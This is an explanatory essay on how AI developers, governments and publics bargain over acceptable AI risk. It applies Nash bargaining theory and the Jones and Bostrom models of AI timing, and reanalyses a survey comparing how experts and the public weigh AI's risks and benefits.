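# Do negotiators weigh AI risks and benefits alike, and what follows if they do not?

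## What it means to weigh AI risk differently

In negotiations over AI risk, AI developers, governments and publics settle how much danger from advanced AI they will accept in return for its benefits. Some negotiate directly, as when White House officials and company executives agree on the terms of a safety accord. Other negotiations happen through draft laws, lobbying and elections. The parties may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be compared with the good that AI could do, or who gains and who loses. These disagreements are easy to confuse, but it matters which one the parties are having, because better evidence can help resolve a dispute about likelihood but does little to resolve one about who gains and who loses.

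### Who bargains, and over what

The developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that build the most capable models, known as frontier models. In the United States, the White House, Congress and the states all make rules or try to, and they often want different things. Publics seldom take part in negotiations directly and act mostly through elections. After the Democrats' strong showing in the November 2026 midterms, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, told AI companies to expect more congressional oversight and enforcement in the coming year.

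The most concrete bargaining has been over release dates and testing. In May 2026, a draft White House executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before its release. Some industry officials reportedly pushed for as little as 14 days, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. President Trump shelved the draft and in June signed a version with a voluntary review of up to 30 days. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, welcomed the change because laboratories could comply without delaying new models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December,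 they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The parties also bargain over limits on training and liability for harm caused by AI systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces much of the danger to a small number of "go/no-go decisions", such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Several bills in Congress would require evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, according to Tam's survey of frontier AI rules, *United States*. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal penalties for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Developers sometimes favor stricter rules too. In late November 2026, the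 heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for tighter rules and pointed to their own pauses in testing and releasing models, according to Grande's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026).

### The vocabulary of bargaining

Much of the language for analysing such talks comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain from a deal but may disagree about its terms, because they can cooperate in more than one way.

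Nash described each person's preferences with a *utility*, a number for each outcome that is higher for outcomes the person prefers. Utilities also cover gambles. A 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another has a utility of 0.3 times the first outcome's utility plus 0.7 times the second's. The unit is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings, and Bill gains 12 units and Jack 5. This doesn't show that Bill gained more, because doubling all of Jack's numbers would describe the same preferences. Nash also assumed that each bargainer can rank all outcomes consistently, which a government may be unable to do. The Trump administration was divided over how to approach AI, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), so treating the government as a single party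 is a simplification.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if the talks fail. Nash set it at zero on each person's utility scale and described it as no cooperation, while *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) treats it as the utility of the status quo. With AI, the status quo keeps changing. After Trump shelved the May draft, companies kept building models, and the administration had no formal plan for the security risks of the most powerful ones, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Nash also assumed, in his simple case, that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. But a developer that releases a dangerous model affects millions of people who did not consent.

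A deal is *Pareto-optimal* when no change would improve it for one party without making another worse off. If government testers found in 30 days everything they would find in 90, a 90-day review would not be Pareto-optimal, because a 30-day review would help the developer without making the government worse off. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "conflict" for any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal between parties whose interests partly overlap. Their examples include lawsuits, wars and a race to the bottom in legislation.

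Usually many Pareto-optimal deals remain, and the parties prefer different ones. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one. Economists call a formula that combines the parties' payoffs into one number a *welfare function*. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give a small example in which two players can settle on payoffs of 4 and 1, or on 2 and 2. A welfare function that adds up the payoffs favours 4 and 1, while one that gives priority to the worse-off player favours 2 and 2. Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where the parties disagree over which principle should choose among deals that benefit everyone.

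### Three things called a "weight"

A senator who says that public safety should "weigh more" could mean different things. She might mean that companies should give a particular harm more weight when they judge their own plans. That is a claim about *risk-benefit weighting*, which is how much one party counts a unit of harm against a unit of benefit when it judges an outcome. It does not involve comparing that party with others.

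Or she might think that the public's losses should count for more than a company's profits. *Interpersonal weights* are how much one party's gains count against another's when the two are judged together. With the payoffs from Stastny and colleagues, the deal of 4 and 1 beats the equal split of 2 and 2 by 5 to 4 if both players count equally. If the second player counts double, the deals tie at 6, and if that player counts triple, the equal split wins by 8 to 7. Somebody has to choose the multiplier, because the units of utility are arbitrary and the players' preferences therefore don't determine it.

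She might also simply want the public to have more *bargaining power*, which lets a party get more from a deal whether or not it deserves more. Nash assumed that both people had equal bargaining skill, but in real talks one side often has more power. Shortly before Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026, the US Department of Defense labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A government that can cut off a company's customers has more bargaining power, whatever the merits of its views on risk. Developers have bargaining power too, because they can decline a voluntary review.

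Interpersonal weights are limited by each party's power to walk out. A party can reject a deal that leaves it below its disagreement point (what it would get without a deal), even if the deal looks fair to an outsider. Maximising the sum of everyone's utility can produce such a deal, so theorists do not usually count it as a bargaining solution, according to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

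### From a weighting to an acceptable risk level

Suppose a party must decide whether to go ahead with a new model. If all goes well, the model brings a gain *B*. With probability *p* it brings a catastrophe instead, with a loss *L*. Holding back counts as zero. Since the utility of a gamble is an average, going ahead is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*.

Moving everything with *p* to one side gives *B* > *p*(*B* + *L*), so *p* has to stay below

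*p\** = *B* / (*B* + *L*).

This is the party's *acceptable risk level*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still prefers going ahead to holding back. It depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*. A party that considers the loss 9 times as large as the gain accepts a risk of up to 10%, and one that considers it 999 times as large accepts up to 0.1%. Changing the units of utility multiplies *B* and *L* by the same factor and leaves *p\** unchanged, so acceptable risk levels can be compared between parties even though their utilities cannot.

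Now suppose a developer counts the loss as 9 times the gain, a regulator counts it as 999 times the gain, and both put the risk at 1%. Taking the gain as one unit, going ahead is worth 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90 to the developer and 0.99 − 9.99 = −9 to the regulator, so the developer goes ahead and the regulator refuses. Further research into the probability will lead them to agree only if it moves their shared estimate below 0.1%, where both would go ahead, or above 10%, where both would refuse.

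The multiples of 9 and 999 can reflect beliefs about facts as well as values. A party may arrive at 999 because it expects a catastrophe to kill far more people, which is a belief, or because it counts each death more heavily, which is a value. The example is about values only if both sides agree on what success and catastrophe would consist of. Koessler and colleagues name some of the value judgements involved, such as how much human life and future generations count and how cautious to be when little is known. These judgements differ considerably across economic and ethical models of acceptable risk.

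Both sides also have to mean the same thing by *p*. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on risk needs to specify the kind of harm, the time span, the area and a rule about causation. For example, a 1% risk per year differs from a 1% risk per model. Anthropic's draft federal bill of autumn 2026 specifies some of these. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if the model foreseeably threatened, in the near term, to cause more than $1 billion in damage or leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Baker Botts' account gives no numerical threshold for the probability of that harm.

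Holding back may not be safe either. If rivals would cause the same catastrophe anyway with probability *q*, holding back is worth −*qL*, and the limit on total risk becomes (*B* + *qL*)/(*B* + *L*). For the regulator who counts the loss at 999 times the gain, a *q* of 1% raises that limit from 0.1% to about 1.1%, although the regulator still tolerates only about 0.1 percentage points of *added* risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count rivals' expected risks this way, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

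### Why a refusal does not explain itself

Now suppose, using the same simple formula, that the developer and the regulator both count the loss at 9 times the gain, so both accept a risk of up to 10%. The developer estimates the risk at 1% and the regulator at 20%. The developer goes ahead and the regulator refuses, as in the earlier example, so an outsider who saw only their decisions couldn't tell the two disagreements apart. A refusal means only that a party's estimate is above its limit, which can happen with a high estimate and a loose limit or with a low estimate and a strict one.

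One way to find out is to ask what would change the regulator's mind. If the refusal rests on the estimate of 20%, tests that bring the estimate down to 1% should end it. If it rests on a limit of 0.1%, the regulator will accept the same tests and still refuse. But bargainers have reasons not to answer such questions frankly, since admitting to a loose limit shows the other side how much they might concede.

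The dispute over the executive order shows that it can be hard to tell from a stated position whether someone holds different values or different beliefs about the facts. Trump said he postponed the May draft because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Perhaps he values that lead highly, or perhaps he believed that a 90-day review would make the country lose it, or that the models were not very dangerous. Sacks worried that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory, according to Gulf News. People can share that forecast and still disagree about whether the result would be bad. The companies that wanted 14 days may have thought that was long enough to find the serious flaws, but they also earn money sooner when they release sooner.

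### When gains and losses fall on different people

That commercial motive can make two parties disagree even when they accept the same facts and weigh harm and benefit alike. Suppose a release would bring $100 billion if it goes well, $90 billion of it to the developer and $10 billion to the public. A catastrophe would do $1,900 billion of damage. The developer is worth $90 billion and can lose no more than that, so the public would bear the rest. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and count a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained.

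| | Gain if all goes well | Loss in a catastrophe | Average result at 1% risk | Acceptable risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $90 billion | $90 billion | +$88.2 billion | 50% |
| Public | $10 billion | $1,810 billion | −$8.2 billion | 0.55% |
| Both together | $100 billion | $1,900 billion | +$80 billion | 5% |

Here the developer's interests conflict with the public's. At a 10% risk, the developer would still want to go ahead, even though the developer and the public together would lose $100 billion on average. Hammond and colleagues call a situation like this, where selfish incentives diverge from the collective good, a social dilemma. Economists call the public's share of the damage an externality, and Koessler and colleagues cite externalities as a reason regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits.

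At 1%, the two sides have room for a deal, because the developer could pay the public $20 billion in advance and both would expect to come out ahead. Such a payment suits damage that money can repair, but is much less suitable for deaths. Liability instead moves losses back onto the developer. According to Law360, the senators who favour it argue that it would give companies more reason to combat cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. For a catastrophe as large as the one in the table, civil liability would leave the developer's acceptable risk level at 50%, because the developer already stands to lose everything it has. Criminal penalties are not limited by the developer's assets.

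## How values turn into a level of acceptable risk

A party's acceptable risk level, *p\**, depends on how large it considers the loss compared with the gain. Economists and philosophers have tried to derive that comparison from assumptions about how much wealth, long life and future people matter. Their values of *p\** range from below 1% to above 90%. Part of this spread comes from different guesses about what AI can do, but much of it remains when the guesses are the same.

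### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) imagines a planner who decides for everyone how long to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10%, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years, but also carries a 1% chance of human extinction. If humanity survives until the planner stops, it keeps its new level of consumption forever. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

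The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of what survivors consume, with death counting as zero. If *g* is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, after *T* years consumption has multiplied by exp(*gT*) and the chance of survival is exp(−δ*T*), where exp(*x*) is 2.718… raised to the power *x*. Population size does not affect the choice of *T*, because everyone shares in both the growth and the danger.

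Now consider running the AI a little longer. The planner risks the whole utility of life, *u*(*c*), at a rate of δ a year. In return, consumption *c* grows at the rate *g*, which adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) a year, where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. Going on is worthwhile as long as

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) ≤ *g*/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption. The right-hand side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Since 6 is less than 10, the planner starts the AI. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. The planner stops the AI when a year of life is worth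 10 years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how utility rises with consumption. With *log utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If today's consumption is set to 1, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 when consumption has multiplied by exp(4), or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is exp(−0.4), or about 67%. So the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption if humanity survives. For comparison, income per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

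If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the right-hand side falls from 10 to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never starts the AI. The decision changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%, where 10% divided by the risk equals 6. So of two planners with the same values, one who believes the yearly risk is 1% would run the AI for 40 years, while one who believes it is 2% would never start it. Evidence could settle their disagreement only if it were precise enough to distinguish those two risks.

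### Why risk aversion lowers the limit

The planners could also agree on the 1% and differ in how much they value further wealth. Economists describe this with a *coefficient of relative risk aversion*, which is 1 for log utility. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much utility as the doubling before it, so utility has a ceiling however much consumption grows. In units where life today has a utility of 6, that ceiling is 7, so a planner who uses the AI risks losing 6 to gain at most 1.

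At a yearly risk of 1%, this planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57%, and accepts a total extinction risk of about 4%, compared with 33% under log utility. With a coefficient of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a total risk of about 2%. The growth rate and yearly risk are the same in all three cases.

Jones also derives an acceptable risk level directly from a single choice between adopting AI, with a one-time risk of extinction, and continuing ordinary growth of 2% a year. Suppose AI would deliver unlimited consumption at once. With a coefficient of 2, the gain is 1 and the loss is 6, so *p\** would be one-seventh, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling on utility anyway, and under Jones's assumptions this halves the limit to 7.1%. With a coefficient of 3, the limit is 2.6%. With a coefficient of 1 or less, utility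 has no ceiling and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

Differences in wealth can have a similar effect. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for a much higher standard of living. A rich and a poor person with the same coefficient could still disagree about AI, because their different starting levels of consumption give them conflicting interests.

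### What longer lives add

So far the planner has gained only wealth. An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the acceptable one-time risk would then rise from 4.9% to 29% for a coefficient of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for a coefficient of 3.

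Medicine makes such a difference because the ceiling on the utility of consumption does not limit the value of extra years of life. The gain from medicine and the loss from extinction can both be measured in years of life. For a risk-averse planner, the factual question of how far AI will lengthen lives therefore matters much more than whether it will make people rich.

These limits also assume that a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but Jones notes that many people think the two should not count the same, and that this could justify stricter limits.

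### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. His argument centres on longer lives. He leaves out everyone not yet born, a restriction he calls a *person-affecting* perspective. About 170,000 people die every day, so delay also loses lives. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

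His first model is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of catastrophe *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

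(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. In terms of *p\**, the gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40.

The result depends heavily on the medical forecast. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 more years instead of 40. The limit then falls to 33.3%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the limit is 66.7%.

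In reply to a reader on the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to 97%. He does not call a 97% risk acceptable. The model leaves out how the gains and losses fall on different people, and the possibility that an extra year matters less to someone who already has centuries ahead.

The reader had pointed out that the life-expectancy calculation gives the same result if 97% of people are certain to die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that most people would find that deal horrible, even though anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing a technology to go ahead, even when the numbers match. He added that people who care about equality might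 object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies rely on values that the calculation leaves out, so it cannot set a limit on acceptable risk without them.

### How long to wait

In practice, people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next models allow for this, but some people die during the wait. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. In the first year, research removes 5 percentage points of risk, while the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying, so waiting is worthwhile. As the risk shrinks, each year of research removes fewer percentage points. After 9.4 years, waiting is no longer worthwhile, and the risk is about 19% by the paper's formula.

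People who start from a risk of 80% wait longer, 13.8 years, but they launch at the same 19%. The risk at launch depends much more on the speed of research than on the starting risk. If research halves the risk every year, people wait until it is down to about 3%, but if research cuts it by only 1% a year, they launch at about 69%, because waiting longer would lose more lives than it saved. So even people who agree completely on values could launch at very different levels of risk if they disagree about how fast safety research will go.

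Changing the values, with the facts fixed, has a smaller effect in this example. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives waiting times for the case that starts at 50% and improves by a tenth each year:

- If future years count for 3% less with each year that passes, the wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring now count for little.
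- If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years.
- With concave utility on top of both, meaning that each added year counts for less than the one before, the wait is 8.4 years.

Risk aversion matters less here than in the growth model partly because Bostrom assumes much less of it. He uses a coefficient of 0.26 for years of life, a typical value in health economics, whereas Jones uses 2 or 3 for consumption. With a coefficient of 0.26, utility keeps rising without limit as life gets longer. Someone who thinks a thousand years of life would be only slightly better than a hundred has a much higher coefficient and would accept much less risk.

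Discounting matters far more when research makes no progress. In that case, people in the model launch at a risk of 95% without discounting. With 3% discounting, they still launch at 20% but never at 50%.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In the models that include this burst of progress, the best strategy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. If the system can also be tested, the best strategy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. He says these results are not policy recommendations, and he lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development into military or secret programmes.

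### Age, consent and other medicine

A launch date that suits the average person will not suit everyone. Suppose AI medicine would add 20 years to everyone's remaining life. Under the simple model, someone with 10 years left would gain from launching at any risk below 67%, while someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. These limits differ even if both people agree on the facts and value each year of life equally. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

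Choosing one date for everyone requires deciding how much weight to give each person's interests. Giving extra weight to the worst-off brings the date forward, because they have less to lose and often less time to wait. Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. On that view, the interests of the young dominate and the best date is much later. He rejects it, arguing that extra years in old age now seem less attractive largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

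The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that most people think about the choice this way. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that person to dismiss the question rather than accept even 1%. He offers no survey evidence, and he admits that building people's true preferences into such a model would be difficult. But he can point to at least one preference the calculation leaves out, his own concern for future generations.

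Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. This demand is separate from a limit on risk, because someone could accept every number in Bostrom's paper and still believe that no company or government has the right to take that risk for everyone else.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a similar objection on LessWrong. One complained that the comparison with surgery ignores the patient's own wishes, because a planner decides when to operate. Bostrom replied that a patient who has the final say can still use an analysis of the trade-offs, and that the same is true for AI, whoever ought to decide. He added that he would not argue that the paper's perspective is the correct one, and that he sees it as one possible part of a more complicated ethical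 view. He agreed that people's concern for their children favours a later launch, but pointed out that they also care about their ageing parents, which favours an earlier one.

Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. In the simple model, a 3% chance of success is enough to justify that gamble, which is a strong reason to doubt that a society should decide by this calculation alone.

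Other readers questioned the assumption that, without superintelligence, people alive today must die at the usual age. If scientists could slow ageing through ordinary research or with weaker AI, those people would have time to wait. Bostrom accepts this in the paper, writing that it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years if it became clear that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. One critic replied that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though the case for hurrying depends on it. Elsewhere, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said that technical progress had been slow so far. This part of the dispute is mostly about facts, and ordinary medical research could change it.

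### Counting future generations

Even a modest concern for people not yet born lengthens the wait and lowers the risk at launch. One LessWrong reader tested the waiting model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the example that starts at a 50% risk, the paper's formula then gives a wait of almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%.

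People who give future generations full weight have another reason to wait. Suppose humanity could last another million years, each equally valuable. Delaying superintelligence by 10 years would lose at most 0.001% of the total, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. For someone who counts only people now alive, the same 10 years are a quarter of the average remaining life. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from an impersonal perspective, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

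In the growth model, giving the future more weight also lowers the acceptable risk, as long as AI brings only wealth. In Jones's calculations, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a coefficient of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a coefficient of 3. As discounting approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because the planner would be risking an endless future for a limited gain.

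But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the limit, from 30.4% to 91.2% with a coefficient of 2, because the planner counts the extra years that all later generations would live. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The population eventually doubles, so someone who wants to maximize total human welfare would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. Both results assume that people must take the risk now or do without the longer lives. If later generations could get the same medicine after safer development, most of the gain would remain despite the delay, and the case for taking a large risk now would be much weaker.

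Waiting is also less attractive if humanity faces other dangers. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk from launching advanced AI against the background risk that something else destroys humanity first. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he calls any such estimate very speculative. He also concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, which is consistent with the gap between Bostrom's limits and those of people who care about the long-term future.

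Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology in general can make an eventual catastrophe less likely. Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous stage, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. They allow for exceptions, including extreme failures of policy. Their argument concerns progress across all technologies, so it gives less support to speeding up AI alone while safety research stays at its current pace.

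### What present citizens would pay for safety

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts the interests of present citizens, already justifies spending much more on catastrophe prevention than governments do now. If they are right, governments can increase this spending without first settling how much future generations count. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments could not base policy on giving future generations full weight, because that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

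Such an analysis starts from what people pay to avoid small risks. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the *value of a statistical life*, and $10 million is roughly the American figure that Jones uses for a 40-year-old. In a country of 340 million people, a programme that cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths. At $10 million each, it would be worth up to $3.4 trillion to people already alive.

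This sum shows how much a safety measure is worth, but not whether to go ahead with AI once the measure is in place. Someone convinced by Bostrom's case for an early launch could still support the programme, because people alive today also gain from a safer launch in his models. A developer and a regulator with very different limits on acceptable risk might therefore agree to pay for the same safety research.

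The limits remain far apart. The table below gives figures for a single choice between going ahead and holding back for good. Rows based on the same facts differ only in their value judgments. Bostrom's limit is the risk below which launching increases expected years of life, after any discounting. He does not claim that a risk of that size is acceptable overall.

| Model | Facts assumed | Values assumed | Limit on the risk of catastrophe |
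|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth, lifespans unchanged | Risk aversion of 1.01, close to log utility | 35% |
| Jones | 10% growth, lifespans unchanged | Risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | 10% growth, lifespans unchanged | Risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% |
| Jones | Unlimited consumption, lifespans unchanged | Risk aversion of 2, baseline discounting | 7.1% |
| Jones | Unlimited consumption, lifespans unchanged | Risk aversion of 2, more weight on the future | 3.1% |
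| Jones | Unlimited consumption, life expectancy doubled | Risk aversion of 2, baseline discounting | 30.4% |
| Jones | Unlimited consumption, life expectancy doubled | Risk aversion of 2, more weight on the future | 91.2% |
| Bostrom | Remaining life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | Every year of life counts equally | 97.1% |
| Bostrom | Remaining life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Between 20% and 50% |

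## What surveys show about experts and the public

Surveys show that experts view AI more favourably than the public does, mostly because they expect it to be less risky and more useful. There is much weaker evidence that the two groups give the same risk different weight.

### Rating 71 possible futures

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) most directly compares the weights that experts and the public give to AI's risks and benefits. The study surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from improving people's health to destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on six-point scales for how likely they were, how risky they would be for the participant personally, how useful they would be, and how positive or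 negative they would be overall if they came true. Brauner and colleagues call the overall rating *value*, and they converted all ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings, then used regression to find the formula that best predicts overall value from risk and benefit. Among experts, each extra point of risk lowered predicted value by 0.195 points and each extra point of benefit raised it by 0.623, so benefit counted 3.19 times as much as risk. For the public, the figures were 0.361 and 0.703, so benefit counted 1.95 times as much. It therefore takes about 3 points of benefit to make up for 10 points of risk in the experts' formula, and about 5 points in the public's.

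Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts and the public weigh risks and benefits differently, with experts giving less weight to risk. If that is right, better information about AI would not be enough to make the two groups agree.

### Are the weights really different?

Brauner and colleagues' main statistical test can't show whether experts and the public weigh risks and benefits alike. They put both groups into one regression with an indicator for group membership, which had a significant effect of 4.4 points. This indicator only shifts one group's predictions up or down by a fixed amount. The regression has one coefficient for risk and one for benefit, so it assumes that both groups weigh them alike. A test for different weights would need terms that let the coefficients differ between groups.

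The separate regressions allow a rough check of whether the groups differ, because Brauner and colleagues published the standard error of each coefficient, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. The two risk coefficients differ by 0.166, with a standard error of √(0.060² + 0.028²), or about 0.066, so the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. If the groups weighed risk alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large in only about one in 80 surveys. The benefit coefficients differ by 0.080, or about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The regressions therefore give some evidence that experts put less weight on risk than the public does, but little evidence that they weigh benefit differently.

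The ratio of 3.19 is also very imprecise. Given its standard error, the experts' risk coefficient could plausibly be between 0.08 and 0.31. Even if the benefit coefficient is exactly right, benefit could count 2 to 8 times as much as risk. The bottom of that range is close to the public's 1.95.

A second analysis, in the paper's appendix, weakens the case further. Brauner and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each scenario and looked at how value changed from one scenario to the next. The risk coefficients were almost the same, at 0.483 for experts and 0.504 for the public. Experts put somewhat more weight on benefit, but the difference was only 1.6 standard errors. This analysis is arguably more relevant to negotiations because it compares a group's judgements of different outcomes, while the comparison between people shows whether those who see more risk in AI also tend to like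 it less.

General feelings about AI could also distort the coefficients. People who like a technology tend to rate it as both useful and safe, and risk and benefit ratings had a much stronger negative correlation among the public (−0.64) than among experts (−0.30). If a person's general feeling about AI shapes all of their ratings, the risk coefficient partly reflects that feeling, and it could be larger for the public even if both groups weighed risk alike. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that quick ratings of short scenarios capture emotional reactions more than careful weighing.

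### Perceptions matter more than weights

Even if the estimated weights are right, they explain less of the disagreement than the groups' different views of what AI will bring. If the public kept its own ratings of risk and benefit but adopted the experts' weights, its average value rating would rise from about −20 to about −14.

If the public kept its own weights but adopted the experts' ratings, its perceived risk would fall by 15.4 points, adding about 5.6 points of value (15.4 × 0.361). Its perceived benefit would rise by 20.5 points, adding about 14.4 (20.5 × 0.703). Together, these changes would raise the public's average value by 20 points to roughly zero, slightly above the experts' average of −4.

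These perceptions mix factual expectations with values. One person may call AI surveillance risky because she expects a lot of it, and another because he cares deeply about privacy. The ratings also combine how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. Experts rated the risk from AI destroying humanity at 31 and the risk from criminals misusing AI at 78, probably because they considered extinction very unlikely, rating its likelihood at −76. Setting an acceptable risk level requires treating the probability of a catastrophe and the size of the loss separately.

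The scale also does not measure how much worse one harm is than another. Experts gave the destruction of humanity an average value of −81 and criminal misuse −92. Few people would prefer extinction to more crime, but someone who considers extinction a thousand times worse cannot express that on a scale that stops at −100. The coefficients therefore can't be converted into the ratio of loss to gain that determines *p\**.

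The sample of experts is another limitation. Brauner and colleagues recruited them through academic contacts, and 77 of the 119 lived in Germany. Eleven reported only basic knowledge of AI. Their answers may be a poor guide to the views of the executives and engineers who decide whether to release a frontier model.

### Are people who work in industry different?

Industry staff appear to think differently from academics. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest of its kind. They ran it in summer 2024 and first reported on it in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the UK public. Academics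 agreed with the public, and were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission.

The gap of 5 percentage points is small, and the question is about data rather than danger. Industry staff also have an interest in the answer, because their employers need the data. But if academics side with the public against industry on other questions too, a survey of academics will understate how far apart developers and the public are.

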